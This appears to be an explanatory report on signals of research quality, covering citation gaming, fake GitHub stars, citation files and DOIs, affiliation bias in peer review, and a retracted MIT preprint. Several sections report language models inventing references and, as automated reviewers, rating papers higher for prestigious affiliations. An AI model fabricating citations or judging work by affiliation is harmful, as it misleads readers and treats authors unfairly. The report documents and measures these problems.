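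Ibrahim and colleagues propose a citation concentration index to find authors who buy citations in bulk. An author has an index of $n$ if $n$ papers each cite that author at least $n$ times. Among scientists with at least 100 citations, 99% score 12 or lower, whereas the five suspicious authors scored from 23 to 45. Some Nobel laureates exceed 40, because others often cite many of their papers together. The team therefore multiplies the index by the share of an author's citations that come from those $n$ papers, and no laureate scores above 2 after this adjustment. The index would be easy to evade, because an author who buys one citation from each of 500 papers has an index of 1, just like most honest researchers.

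### References invented by language models

Language models have added citations of papers that don't exist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. They matched 95.1% in two large databases, removed items that weren't academic works, corrected badly parsed titles, and looked for the rest on Google Scholar. Some references couldn't be found even before ChatGPT, usually because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the team counted only the rise above that earlier rate as invented.

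By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on the biology server bioRxiv, 0.27% in the journal archive PubMed Central, and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law. The projected total for 2025 was 146,932 invented references. They were spread thinly over many papers, so blocking a few bad authors would not remove most of them.

Invented references seem more common when counted by paper than by reference, because a single one is enough for a paper to count. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations (2026)* reports an investigation that found at least one invented reference in 60 of 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one. The arXiv papers in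 the study by Zhao and colleagues have about 30 references each, so a rate of 0.39% of references means one invented reference for every eight or nine papers.

Detectors of invented references produce both false positives and false negatives. *Testing Our Foundations (2026)*, a study of computing education research, started with 464 suspicious references, but manual checks confirmed only 30 as invented. An automatic filter that rejected every suspicious reference would mostly have penalized authors for references not confirmed as invented. Zhao and colleagues probably miss some invented references, because they accept a title if several papers on Google Scholar cite it, even if a model gave the same false reference to several authors.

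Moderators and journals don't stop most invented references. Papers that arXiv's moderators reject contain far more of them than papers they accept, but an estimated 78.8% of invented references still get through. Among bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published version.

An invented reference can benefit a real researcher, even though it can't raise a real paper's citation count. Google Scholar counted citations of nonexistent papers towards Ibrahim and colleagues' invented author, and it might do the same for a real one. Zhao and colleagues found that real researchers named in invented references had on average 58.3% more citations than those named in comparable real references. The names were also more often male, by 6.4 percentage points.

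The real references in the same papers may matter more because there are so many of them. They also leaned towards prominent authors, which suggests that language models recommend people who are already famous. Models also cite popular papers more accurately. When Rao and Callison-Burch asked three models with web search for reference entries, only 50.9% were fully correct, and accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones. A wrong title or identifier can keep a database from crediting a citation, and each lost citation matters more for new papers because they have the fewest.

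## Citation files, DOIs and stars on code repositories

Researchers often use software without listing it in their references. *Best practices in software citation* (Van-Lane, Broekgaarden et al., 2026) cites a manual analysis of 90 biology articles in which only 31–43% of software mentions came with a formal citation, and in larger studies the rate was as low as 16–25%. Among formal citations, 84–89% point to an article rather than to the software. Citation counts therefore miss most uses of a research program, which leaves anyone judging a repository with the signals on its own page. These are the citation file and the DOI, which the owner supplies, and the stars, which are supposed to come from other users.

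### What a citation file contains

A minimal citation file, modelled on the example in Helmholtz's *Citation File Format*, looks like this:

```yaml
cff-version: 1.2.0
message: "Please cite this if it helps your work."
title: "Example Solver"
authors:
  - family-names: Doe
    given-names: Jane
version: 1.0.0
doi: 10.5281/zenodo.0000000
date-released: 2026-03-01
```

| Field | What the owner enters |
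|---|---|
| cff-version | The version of the file format, which programs need in order to read the rest |
| message | A request to cite the software |
| title | The software's name |
| authors | The people to credit, sometimes with an ORCID (a permanent identifier for a researcher) |
| version | The release that the citation refers to |
| doi | The software's permanent identifier, if it has one |
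| date-released | The date of that release |

An optional block called preferred-citation lets the owner ask for a citation of something else, usually a paper about the software.

Developers and maintainers normally fill in these fields themselves. UCSB Research Data Services' *Don’t Let Your Code Go Uncredited* (2026), a university handout, suggests copying an example or using a web form. Astronomers can get the file even more quickly from the Astrophysics Source Code Library, a registry of astronomy software that can generate it from its own entries. *It's your software! Get it cited the way you want!* (2022) advises authors to treat the generated file as a starting point and correct it.

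When GitHub detects a citation file in a repository, it converts the contents into a citation that visitors can copy. GitHub introduced the feature because researchers who write open-source software often get little recognition for it. Zenodo, a free research archive supported by CERN, uses the same file to fill in its own records, according to *Software publications with rich metadata* (2022). Neither process, as described, includes running the code or confirming that the listed authors wrote it. If a repository owner named a famous researcher as the author, GitHub would still generate the citation.

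A repository can have a citation file and releases even if its code does nothing. Ecosyste.ms' *cff-github-zenodo* page lists a 2.93-kilobyte repository titled "pseudoSoftware", which has a citation file and two releases. Its owner made it only to demonstrate how the file works with GitHub and Zenodo.

Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open-source projects, also computes a "Science Score" that closely resembles the invented scorer. Its inputs include a citation file, DOI references, contributors' academic email addresses and the similarity of the project's vocabulary to scientific writing. On Ecosyste.ms' *cff-in-the-wild* page, a project from a 2022 hack day scores 54%. It has a citation file, two similar metadata files and academic addresses for two of its six contributors, but its vocabulary similarity is only 12.7%. These inputs are reasonable for estimating whether a project is related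 to science, which is the score's purpose, but the score doesn't measure quality.

### How a release gets a DOI

Most of the work of getting a DOI is automatic. *A Practical Primer on Software Citation in Research* describes the usual route for a project on GitHub:

1. The owner switches on the Zenodo connection in the repository's settings.
2. The owner tags a version of the code as a release.
3. Zenodo archives a copy of that release and assigns it a DOI.

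Zenodo gives each software release its own DOI and assigns a "concept DOI" to the software as a whole. Someone who wants to repeat an analysis needs the DOI of the exact release, because different versions can give different results.

With this route, Zenodo issues the DOI only after archiving the release, so the citation file inside that release can't contain the release's own DOI. The owner can enter the concept DOI instead, or use a tool that reserves a DOI and writes it into the file before publishing. An automated check that penalised outdated DOIs would therefore penalise some careful owners who followed the standard steps.

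A Zenodo DOI makes it likely that readers can still find the files years later. It isn't evidence that the files are good, because Zenodo accepts files of any kind. Some other DOIs involve a review. The *Journal of Open Source Software* (JOSS), for example, has reviewers examine the software and a short article before it assigns the article a DOI. A program that only checks whether a README contains a DOI would score both kinds the same.

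### How common and how accurate the files are

GitHub had about 500 citation files in 2018. By April 2022 it had more than 7,000, according to *CFF in the wild* (Druskat, 2022). There seems to be no reliable count for 2026. Ecosyste.ms' *cfftracker* page shows a total of 0, with a warning that changes to GitHub's search system have made its data unreliable.

Druskat, one of the format's creators, also asked whether owners keep the files up to date and whether the files match the latest release. *Does Research Software Agree with Itself?* (Shan, 2026) partly answers these questions. It compares up to seven machine-readable descriptions of each of 117 research software projects, such as the citation file, DOI record, README and entry in a package registry (a catalogue from which programmers install software). Of these projects, 48 had a citation file and 20 had an archival DOI.

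Shan found at least two comparable descriptions for only 62 projects, and in 52 of them (84%) the descriptions disagreed about the title, authors, version, year or DOI. Shan checked 338 of the program's verdicts by hand and found 98.5% of them correct, so the disagreements are real, but many are harmless. Of 93 conflicts over titles, 61 involved a package registry, where "MPI for Python", for example, is listed as "mpi4py". Excluding the registries raised the share of title comparisons that agreed from 44% to 64%.

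Half of the conflicts between descriptions that Shan checked by hand came from confusing software with papers. Of 32 citation files with a preferred citation, 28 pointed to a record that did not match the software's metadata. Such a mismatch can be legitimate, because a paper about a program may have a different title and different authors. Still, two people who follow different instructions on the same page may credit different people.

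Code can have consistent metadata and still be unsound. No published study appears to have tested whether code with a citation file is more likely to run, or to reproduce its results, than code without one. The likelihood ratio of 3 in the earlier repository example was an assumption.

The closest evidence is *Open Science in Astrophysics*, in which Joshi and Croft (2026) studied 53,194 papers and found that those linking to code on GitHub had 16% more citations than otherwise similar papers. The finding is about sharing code rather than adding a citation file, and citations are a poor guide to soundness.

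In their review of software metrics, Malviya-Thakur and colleagues grade the evidence behind each family of metrics as established, emerging or anticipated. They grade credit metrics, which include citation files and DOIs, as "emerging", meaning that the support is partial or comes from related work. That grade applies to how well the metrics measure recognition for the people who made the software. They treat the reliability of code as a separate family, with indicators such as test coverage and defect rates.

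Citation files and DOIs are also used in metrics of whether software is findable and reusable. The review warns that these metrics can lead to "checkbox compliance without behavior change". A project can meet every criterion and still be of no use to anyone else.

### Which projects lack the file

Shan found citation files in 26 of 87 projects in supercomputing and quantum computing (30%). The rate was much higher among community-reviewed packages, with 10 of 15 from JOSS and 12 of 15 from pyOpenSci, a group that reviews Python packages. These higher rates are probably inflated, because Shan included reviewed packages only if they had at least two machine-readable descriptions, and a citation file counted as one. Reviewed packages also differ from supercomputing software in many other ways, so the gap may not mean that a citation file is a good sign of reviewed software.

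Code written for a single analysis is less likely to have a citation file. *Structuring data analysis projects in the Open Science era with Kerblam!* (2024) reports that such files are not yet common in data-analysis projects, though nearly all of these projects have a README. This code's soundness matters because it often supports a published result, but the people who wrote it may not expect anyone to reuse it or cite it separately.

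R packages often keep their citation instructions in a file called inst/CITATION, which GitHub also recognises. A scorer that looked only for CITATION.cff would miss these files. Shan had to exclude 185 JOSS candidates because they weren't on GitHub, and a ranking built from GitHub data would leave them out too.

A paper can't earn points from its repository if its code isn't public, and even within astrophysics, sub-fields differ in how often their papers link to code. Joshi and Croft found GitHub links for 0.9% of papers on galaxies and cosmology and 0.5% of papers on the solar system. Both figures are low partly because the study counted only links recorded in NASA's literature database.

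Nobody appears to have counted citation files by institution, but Malviya-Thakur and colleagues point out that good documentation and citation infrastructure depend on institutional support, including the research software engineers that some universities employ. A researcher with no such colleague may never have heard of the citation file format, though this disadvantage is easy to remove once they know about it.

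### How researchers detect fake stars

Stars are harder for an honest owner to obtain, because other people have to notice the repository. They also depend on publicity, since a paper's release brings readers to its repository whatever the state of the code. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026), which studied repositories of safety tests for language models, found that star counts typically climb quickly after the paper is released.

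Van-Lane and colleagues nonetheless recommend that funders and institutions accept stars, downloads and other activity as evidence of a program's impact. Their aim is reasonable, because citations alone give software authors too little credit. But accepting stars as evidence would also give these authors a reason to buy them, and a web search turns up about a dozen sellers.

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of the trade in fake stars. Its detector, StarScout, searched for two patterns in public records of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024, which contained 326 million stars.

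One type of account that StarScout flags is the throwaway, which has starred a single repository and done at most one other thing, in the same repository on the same day. Some real people also sign up, star something and never return, so StarScout ignores these accounts unless the repository has at least 50 suspected fake stars, a common minimum order from sellers.

The other pattern is accounts that move in lockstep. A seller who controls a group of accounts will use them again and again, and has to deliver each order within the promised time. StarScout looks for a group of accounts $U$ and a group of repositories $R$ such that

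$$|U|\ge 50,\qquad |R|\ge 10,\qquad |U_r|\ge 0.5\times 50=25\ \text{ for every } r\in R,$$

where $U_r$ is the set of accounts in $U$ that starred repository $r$ within a single 30-day window. Different accounts can star different repositories, as long as each repository gets at least 25 stars from the group in its own window. Ordinary users rarely overlap this much. A seller could escape by delivering more slowly or by reusing accounts less, but either would make the service slower or more expensive to run.

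A repository can receive fake stars without buying any, because fake accounts also star popular projects to look normal. StarScout therefore attributes a campaign to a repository only if fake stars exceed 10% of its total stars and, in at least one month, it gained more than 50 fake stars, making up more than half of that month's new stars.

### How many stars are fake

StarScout found about 6.0 million suspected fake stars, just under 2% of all stars in the records. The stricter test for campaigns left 3.81 million of them, spread over 18,617 repositories. The problem peaked in July 2024, when 16.66% of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars that month had been involved in a campaign. A campaign by definition brings in more than 50 fake stars in a month, so many of these repositories counted as popular only because of the stars they had bought. The 16.66% figure therefore doesn't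 show how common cheating is among well-known projects. Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories appeared in the available records of GitHub's trending page.

Nobody can check directly whether a given star is fake, so He and colleagues tested StarScout indirectly. It flagged 81% of the repositories in a malware campaign that other researchers had already exposed. By January 2025, 90% of the repositories with suspected fake-star campaigns had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample with at least 50 stars. This strongly suggests that something was wrong with them, although GitHub may have removed many of them for malware rather than for their stars. He and colleagues warn that StarScout's evidence isn't enough to punish any particular owner.

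Most of the deleted repositories had names that advertised pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and were probably traps for spreading malware. Of the roughly 580 surviving repositories that He and colleagues classified, 96 concerned AI or language models, and many of those accompanied academic papers. Another repository looked like an ordinary machine-learning project for six months before its owner added a link to malware. It still had 175 of its 197 suspected fake stars more than a year after receiving them.

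### Whether fake stars work

He et al. also tested whether fake stars attract real ones, following repositories month by month and controlling for fixed differences between them. A 1% increase in fake stars was followed by 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after. From then on the association was negative, at about −0.04%. A 1% increase in real stars was followed by 0.36% more real stars the next month. The promotional effect of fake stars was weak and lasted less than two months.

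These are correlations, so something else may explain the later decline. An inexperienced owner might both buy stars and run a project that people soon lose interest in. To rule this out, somebody other than the owner has to decide which repositories get the stars.

In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026) randomly chose 100 of 622 Python packages that had just appeared in the main Python registry in April 2023. They asked people they knew to star all 100, and bought another 50 stars for each of 25 of them. Compared with packages left alone, the median star count rose by 20 in the group without bought stars and by 69 in the group with them. At the vendor's 2024 price of 10 cents a star, the purchase would have cost about $125.

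The bought stars had no detectable effect on downloads a month later or at four more checks up to October. They didn't lead to more code contributions or more reported problems, and the team found no sign that they attracted more real stars. But only 25 packages received bought stars, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one He and colleagues estimated.

In a second, much larger experiment, Shen and colleagues used a script to download each of 4,823 packages 100 times and compared them with 19,142 others. If people were drawn to packages with high download counts, the gap between the two groups should have kept growing. It stayed at 72 to 75 downloads for four months, which is roughly what the script had added. This is good evidence that a modest boost doesn't attract further downloads to a typical package. It can't rule out a large effect on a few packages,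 because downloads vary widely.

Shen and colleagues suggest that developers look past the star count because a bad package will cause them trouble later. Both experiments used small boosts and mostly obscure packages, so a campaign with thousands of stars might still work. The results also concern people who can read the documentation before installing a package. A program that accepts every repository above a fixed number of stars, as some training-data filters do, will also accept those that pass the threshold with fake stars. Shen and colleagues raise the same worry about AI coding agents that choose packages with little human oversight, but they didn't test any.

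### What each signal costs to fake

He and colleagues collected sellers' prices in July 2024, which allows a rough comparison.

| Signal | Money | Time | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation file | None | Minutes | None |
| Zenodo DOI | None | Minutes | The owner has to publish a release |
| 50 stars | About $6 to $81 | Hours to a month, as sellers advertise | GitHub bans the practice and may remove the stars |

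Bought stars may not last. All the stars that Shen and colleagues bought came from accounts created around the same time, a few weeks before the purchase. The median star count of the packages that received them later fell from about 70 to 22, which suggests that GitHub had removed the bought stars.

A Zenodo DOI, like a citation file, fails Spence's test because it is as easy to get for broken code as for working code. Stars come closer to passing, since a useful project gets them free while a useless one has to buy them. At 10 cents each, 50 stars would cost only $5, but 10,000 would cost about $1,000, and such a large order would be harder to hide. A very high count is therefore better evidence of real attention than a modest one.

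A low star count is weak evidence of poor quality. Before the experiment, the median package in Shen and colleagues' sample had no stars, so a filter that required 50 would have rejected most of these new packages, whatever their quality. An owner can add a missing citation file in an afternoon but has no honest way to get 50 stars that quickly.

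## Institutional affiliation as a sign of quality

An author can add a citation file without anyone else's approval, but can honestly claim an affiliation only if a university or company has hired or admitted them. An affiliation could therefore be some evidence of a paper's quality. The most sought-after institutions choose from the largest pool of applicants. Rich institutions also provide equipment, assistants and colleagues who may catch a mistake before publication. Employers can also investigate misconduct and dismiss those responsible, so an employed author has more to lose by inventing data.

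These are reasons to expect better papers on average, but they don't show how much better. The usual evidence, that researchers at prestigious universities publish more and get more citations, doesn't show this either.

### Talent, resources and the single paper

Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) note in *Bias at the Borderline* that an institution's rank predicts how productive and prominent its researchers become, beyond what individual factors explain. In *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the effect of the workplace from that of the person. They followed 2,453 early-career computer scientists in the United States and Canada and matched people with similar backgrounds who had taken jobs at more and less prestigious departments. The prestige of the current department drove later productivity, while the prestige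 of where they had trained did not.

Much of the productivity advantage of elite universities seems to come from extra labour. *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities* (Zhang, Wapman and colleagues, 2022) found that professors at prestigious American universities have larger groups of funded students and postdocs. The number of papers that professors wrote without their groups did not increase much with prestige.

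Suppose a rich university's 100 professors publish 300 papers a year and a poor university's 100 professors publish 100, because the rich university pays for more assistants. If 20% of the papers from each are sound, the rich university produces three times as many sound papers and three times as many unsound ones. A paper from either university has a 20% chance of being sound, so the affiliation has a likelihood ratio of 1.

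Audit experiments avoid this problem by showing judges identical work under different names or institutions. They measure whether judges respond to the affiliation, but determining whether judges are right to respond requires evidence about how the papers turn out.

### What names and institutions do to reviewers

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes an early experiment by Peters and Ceci. With the authors' permission, they resubmitted twelve published papers to the journals that had printed them, under false names and invented institutions such as the "Northern Plains Center for Research". Editors and reviewers failed to recognize nine of the papers, and the journals rejected eight of those, often for serious flaws in method. But nobody resubmitted papers under the original affiliations for comparison, and some rejections would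 have happened anyway. When a large machine-learning conference reviewed a set of papers twice, the results implied that only 38–64% of the accepted papers would be accepted again.

Kanu Okike and colleagues ran a better-controlled test at an orthopaedic journal. According to Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016), they gave 119 reviewers the same invented manuscript, which contained five subtle errors. Some reviewers saw the names of two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, from prominent institutions, and 87% of them recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who saw no names. Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors' identities* (2016) reports that 62 reviewers saw the names, so the gap comes to about a dozen people.

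Seeing the names made reviewers more generous, including about the methods, but the two groups did not differ in how many errors they found. The experiment can't separate the effect of the authors' fame from that of their institutions, because reviewers saw both or neither.

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of an author's fame alone. The study used a real finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper. The cleanest comparison uses 313 reports from people whose invitation named no author, so an author's name could not affect who agreed to review.

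Of these reviewers, 65% recommended rejection when the manuscript named only Inoua, 48% when it named nobody and 23% when it named only Smith. Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the data supported the conclusions. The effect is large, but it comes from one paper and an extreme contrast in fame. Affiliation can't explain it, because it was the same throughout.

The named author also affected who agreed to review. Among researchers who answered an invitation that named Smith, 38.5% agreed, compared with 28.5% for Inoua. Those who agreed despite seeing Inoua's name were more lenient, which partly offset the disadvantage.

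Tomkins and colleagues estimated the effects of fame and affiliation separately, using 500 real submissions to a conference on web search. They randomly divided the reviewers into a group that saw who the authors were and a group that didn't, and assigned most papers to two reviewers from each. They then tested whether an author's fame or affiliation made the first group favour a paper more than the second group's scores would predict.

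Having an author from a top-50 university multiplied a paper's odds of a positive recommendation by 1.58, having a famous author by 1.63, and having an author from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook by 2.10. If a paper had a 25% chance of a positive recommendation, an author from a top-50 university would raise it to about 35%, and an author from one of those companies to about 41%. Reviewers who saw the authors' identities also volunteered to review fewer papers (19.9 on average, compared with 24.9 for reviewers who didn't) and preferred papers from top universities and companies.

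The method has a weakness, which Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019) set out in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*. Blinded scores are a noisy measure of quality, and in this experiment two blinded reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.38. If papers from top universities really are better, adjusting for a noisy score removes only part of the difference, and the rest looks like bias. In a simplified linear model,

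$$\text{apparent bias}=\text{true bias}+\beta\,(1-\lambda)\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the real gap in quality between the two groups of papers, $\beta$ is how strongly quality affects the verdict, and $\lambda$ is the share of the variation in blinded scores that reflects real quality. Averaging two reviewers who correlate at 0.38 gives a $\lambda$ of about 0.55, so nearly half of any real gap would show up as bias. In Stelmakh and colleagues' simulations, a test designed to raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time could do so 50% of the time or more.

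By the same rough calculation, noise could explain the whole top-university effect only if papers from those universities were better by about 0.7 standard deviations of the blinded score. That is a large gap, so noise probably explains some of the effect but not all of it. Stelmakh and colleagues don't claim that there was no bias. They also note that the two groups of reviewers chose and received papers in different ways, which could further distort the comparison.

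An experiment at an early-career economics workshop isolated the effect of affiliation more cleanly. Under the design that Carreras et al. (2023) registered as *Don't judge a paper by its cover*, the organisers removed titles and names from the submitted abstracts and showed affiliations to only some reviewers. Favero (2025), in *judging the paper by its cover affiliation bias in conference admissions*, reports a substantial bias towards prestigious institutions, mainly among reviewers from similarly ranked ones. If reviewers were simply treating affiliation as evidence of quality, those at lower-ranked institutions should have shown the same bias.

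### Why some studies find little bias

*Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* (Nielsen, Baker and colleagues, 2021) describes a much larger experiment, which found almost no effect of affiliation on ratings. In it, 4,147 scientists in six disciplines each rated an abstract from their own discipline. The abstract carried the name of a high-status American university, a lower-status American university or a lower-status university elsewhere. Across the disciplines, any effect was probably no larger than about 0.1 standard deviations in either direction. Only two of 36 comparisons were statistically significant, about what chance would produce, and one of those went against the prestigious university.

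Failure to notice the affiliation can't explain this result, because the results were similar among participants who later identified it correctly. The low stakes might explain it, since participants had no real decision to make, and Nielsen and colleagues suggest that effects could be larger when reviewers do. The participants were also asked to read an abstract carefully, whereas readers ordinarily may use the affiliation to decide whether to read it at all. The famous researchers in the Okike and Huber experiments were also a much stronger cue than a university's name.

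Studies of real submissions give mixed results as well. Tomkins and colleagues summarise an experiment by the economist Rebecca Blank at the *American Economic Review*, which randomly assigned 1,498 papers to reviewers who knew who the authors were or reviewers who didn't. Authors at the top and bottom institutions fared about the same either way, while those at middling institutions did better when reviewers knew who they were. *Effect of blinded peer review on abstract acceptance* (2006) examined the American Heart Association's switch to blinded review of conference abstracts after 2001. According to Nielsen and colleagues, open review had favoured prestigious American institutions. This evidence is weaker than Blank's because it compares different years rather than randomly assigned papers.

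Ibrahim and colleagues looked at final decisions at ICLR, which hides authors' names from reviewers. When the reviewers' scores don't settle a case, an area chair decides. Among these borderline papers, those with no author from a top-25 institution had an acceptance rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower than others with the same scores. The gap was 3.4 points for papers whose authors an earlier preprint could reveal, and only 0.2 points for the rest. This pattern is consistent with affiliation influencing decisions less when it stays hidden, but authors choose whether to post a preprint, so the two sets of papers may differ in other ways.

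If the chairs unfairly favoured papers from top institutions by holding outsiders to a higher standard, outsiders' papers should have done better afterwards than those from top institutions, among both accepted and rejected papers. Ibrahim and colleagues compared citations, measures of novelty and where rejected papers eventually appeared. None of their 27 tests, which also covered country and gender, showed a higher standard for the disadvantaged group after correction for multiple testing.

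The chairs may have used affiliation to guess, fairly accurately, at quality that the scores had missed. In that case affiliation is informative, although double-blind review exists to stop people using it. Alternatively, prestige itself may attract citations and help papers into good venues, so the chairs could have held outsiders to a higher standard without it showing in those outcomes. Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted citations for the authors' earlier reach, but no adjustment is likely to remove this problem completely. Even if the chairs guessed well, their guesses changed only a few decisions in every hundred.

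### Language models as reviewers

Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Justice in Judgment*, gave nine language models 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, half of them accepted. They attached each paper in turn to authors at eight highly ranked and eight low-ranked universities, and compared the ratings in pairs. All nine models favoured the highly ranked universities, but most pairs were ties. These are the results for five of the models on the accepted papers:

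| Model | Higher rating with highly ranked university | Higher rating with low-ranked university | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% | 7.4% | 67.4% |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7% | 9.8% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 15.3% | 6.2% | 78.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 94.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% | 1.1% | 97.2% |

Because a model's final rating can hide small preferences, Macharla Vasu and colleagues also calculated an average of all possible ratings, weighted by how likely the model was to give each one. Ministral 8B's average was higher for the highly ranked university in 68.6% of pairs and for the low-ranked one in 26.6%, which they call a hidden bias. The percentages count any difference, even 0.01 points on a ten-point scale, so they do not show how large the differences were.

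Some of the models' written reviews were more explicit about affiliation. One included "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign", and another treated the University of Lagos as a possible sign of limited resources.

The 2025 version of *Justice in Judgment* also compared each paper with a copy that had no author information, using an acceptance threshold that matched ICLR's. With Gemini, adding a highly ranked university turned 16.7% of rejections into acceptances, and adding a low-ranked one turned 10.3%. Adding a highly ranked university also turned 10.3% of acceptances into rejections, compared with 17.5% for a low-ranked one. Prestige can't explain why adding a top university would get accepted papers rejected. Much of the flipping seems to come from adding any author line at all, and the part due to prestige is the difference of six or seven points between high- and low-ranked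 universities.

*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a single model, GPT-4o-mini, on ten papers from the journal *PNAS*. The researchers combined 40 invented names with Harvard, Stanford and two little-known public universities in the same states, and collected 402,500 responses. In every field, the model gave lower quality scores to papers attributed to the little-known universities. The effect on recommendations to reject was smaller, and mostly disappeared after correction for multiple tests. One difference that remained was that, relative to men, women at the little-known universities received more of these recommendations than women at Harvard and Stanford. The results are less firm than the number of responses suggests, because all the responses concern the same ten good papers.

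GPT-4o-mini recommended rejection 1.7 percentage points less often when a submission named any author than when it named none, a difference of about a quarter of the average rejection rate. A journal that blinded only some of its submissions would therefore put those at a disadvantage. Blinding also takes more than removing the names. The model initially identified who wrote six of the ten papers, whose titles and authors had circulated before publication, so Howell and colleagues altered the titles and abstracts until it no longer could.

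Other studies report negligible effects of affiliation. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five open models to guess which quarter of the journal rankings each of 200 papers came from. Changing the affiliation made no significant difference for any model. The paper also describes an earlier test of GPT-3.5 on 30 abstracts, in which acceptance rates differed by 1.7 percentage points between higher- and lower-tier institutions.

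The transplantation result is weak evidence that models are fair. They picked the right quarter at most 35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and they put most papers in the middle two quarters whatever the affiliation. With only four possible answers, small preferences would not show up, as happened in the many ties above. The contrast in prestige may also have been too mild, because the ranking used to choose affiliations had the National Institutes of Health at the top and the Walter Reed Army Institute, a well-known medical research centre, at the bottom.

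*Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring* (Sajeva and Merialdo, 2026) uses whole CVs instead of a single affiliation. Across four models, a weak CV lowered scores more consistently than a strong CV or a famous name raised them. But many abstracts already had top marks, so Sajeva and Merialdo looked for rises among the lowest-scoring tenth and for falls among the highest-scoring tenth. This could produce the regressional effect described earlier, because extreme scores tend to move back towards the average after any small change to the prompt.

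The experiments suggest that many models have a small preference for prestigious institutions, which matters mainly for borderline papers. All nine models in *Justice in Judgment* came out before the ICLR 2025 deadline, and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so the preference could be much larger or smaller in current models.

### Invented, borrowed and bought affiliations

An author who doesn't have an affiliation can make one up. As described earlier, preprint servers posted invented papers about fake news even though the author's university didn't exist. Code repositories check even less. GitHub lets users type any employer into their profiles, and Git, the program that records changes to code, attaches whatever name and email address the user enters in its settings. A program that searches for a university's name or email domain therefore relies almost entirely on what users say about themselves.

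Claiming a post at a real university is riskier, because the university may find out and object. Some universities, however, pay researchers to affiliate with them. Yudhijit Bhattacharjee reported in *Science* in 2011 that King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia had signed part-time contracts with more than 60 leading scientists. It offered one Harvard astronomer $72,000 a year to spend a few weeks on campus and to add the university as a second affiliation on a public list of highly cited researchers.

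University rankings make such contracts worthwhile. The Shanghai ranking, for example, bases 20% of a university's score on its number of highly cited researchers. In 2023 *El País* reported that the University of Córdoba in Spain had suspended a prolific chemist for 13 years without pay because he had worked for universities in Saudi Arabia and Russia while holding a full-time post at Córdoba.

The papers in these cases may be sound, and many researchers have honest reasons to list two institutions, but the practice distorts the ranking. When the university's rank rises, everyone there has a more impressive affiliation, including people whose work has nothing to do with the hired scientists. A program that grades affiliations by rank would then give all of them a higher grade.

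### The preprint that MIT disowned

In late 2024 a second-year doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* on arXiv. The paper described a large American company that had given an AI tool to its 1,018 materials scientists in random order. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Daron Acemoglu, who had just shared the Nobel prize in economics, and David Autor, another leading MIT economist, praised the work in the *Wall Street Journal*. The student submitted it to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, one of the field's most prestigious journals.

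In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials research contacted the two professors. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that he questioned how the technology worked and how a laboratory could have made such gains without him hearing about it. The professors couldn't resolve his doubts and took them to MIT, which held a confidential review.

On 16 May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research. It asked arXiv and the journal to withdraw the paper, and said the student was no longer at the university. MIT cited privacy rules and did not publish its review, so outsiders don't know exactly what it found.

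A program that relied on metadata would have had little reason to change its score:

| Proxy | Before MIT's announcement | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | MIT | Existing copies still name MIT |
| arXiv link | Leads to the paper | Leads to a page that marks it as withdrawn |
| DOI | Identifies the paper | Still identifies it |
| Citations | Accumulating | Earlier citations still count |
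| Vocabulary | Typical of an economics paper | The same in existing copies |

The program would have to read the withdrawal notice, which did not exist for the first several months. Selection and resources did not protect readers here, since MIT had admitted the student and two of its best-known economists had endorsed the results. Accountability worked, but only after someone who knew the subject questioned the content. If an author without an affiliation had posted the same paper, fewer people would probably have believed it, but no university would have investigated it.

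## What a link to arXiv shows

arXiv could post the paper that MIT later disowned because it doesn't peer-review what it posts. It does run lighter checks, and it has tightened them several times since October 2025. A link to a paper from late 2026 is therefore slightly better evidence than a link to one from 2024, though neither shows that anyone has checked the result.

### From account to announcement

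To submit to arXiv, an author needs an account and, the first time they submit in a subject area, an endorsement. This usually means that an established arXiv author vouches for them as a member of the field. According to arXiv's help page *How do I become an endorser?*, endorsers typically need two to five papers in related categories that arXiv first made public between three months and five years ago.

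arXiv asks endorsers to know the author or see the paper, but doesn't expect them to read it in detail or confirm that it is correct. It also asks them to refuse people who don't know the basic facts of the field, or whose work has no connection with current research. Endorsements are private, so readers can't find out who vouched for an author.

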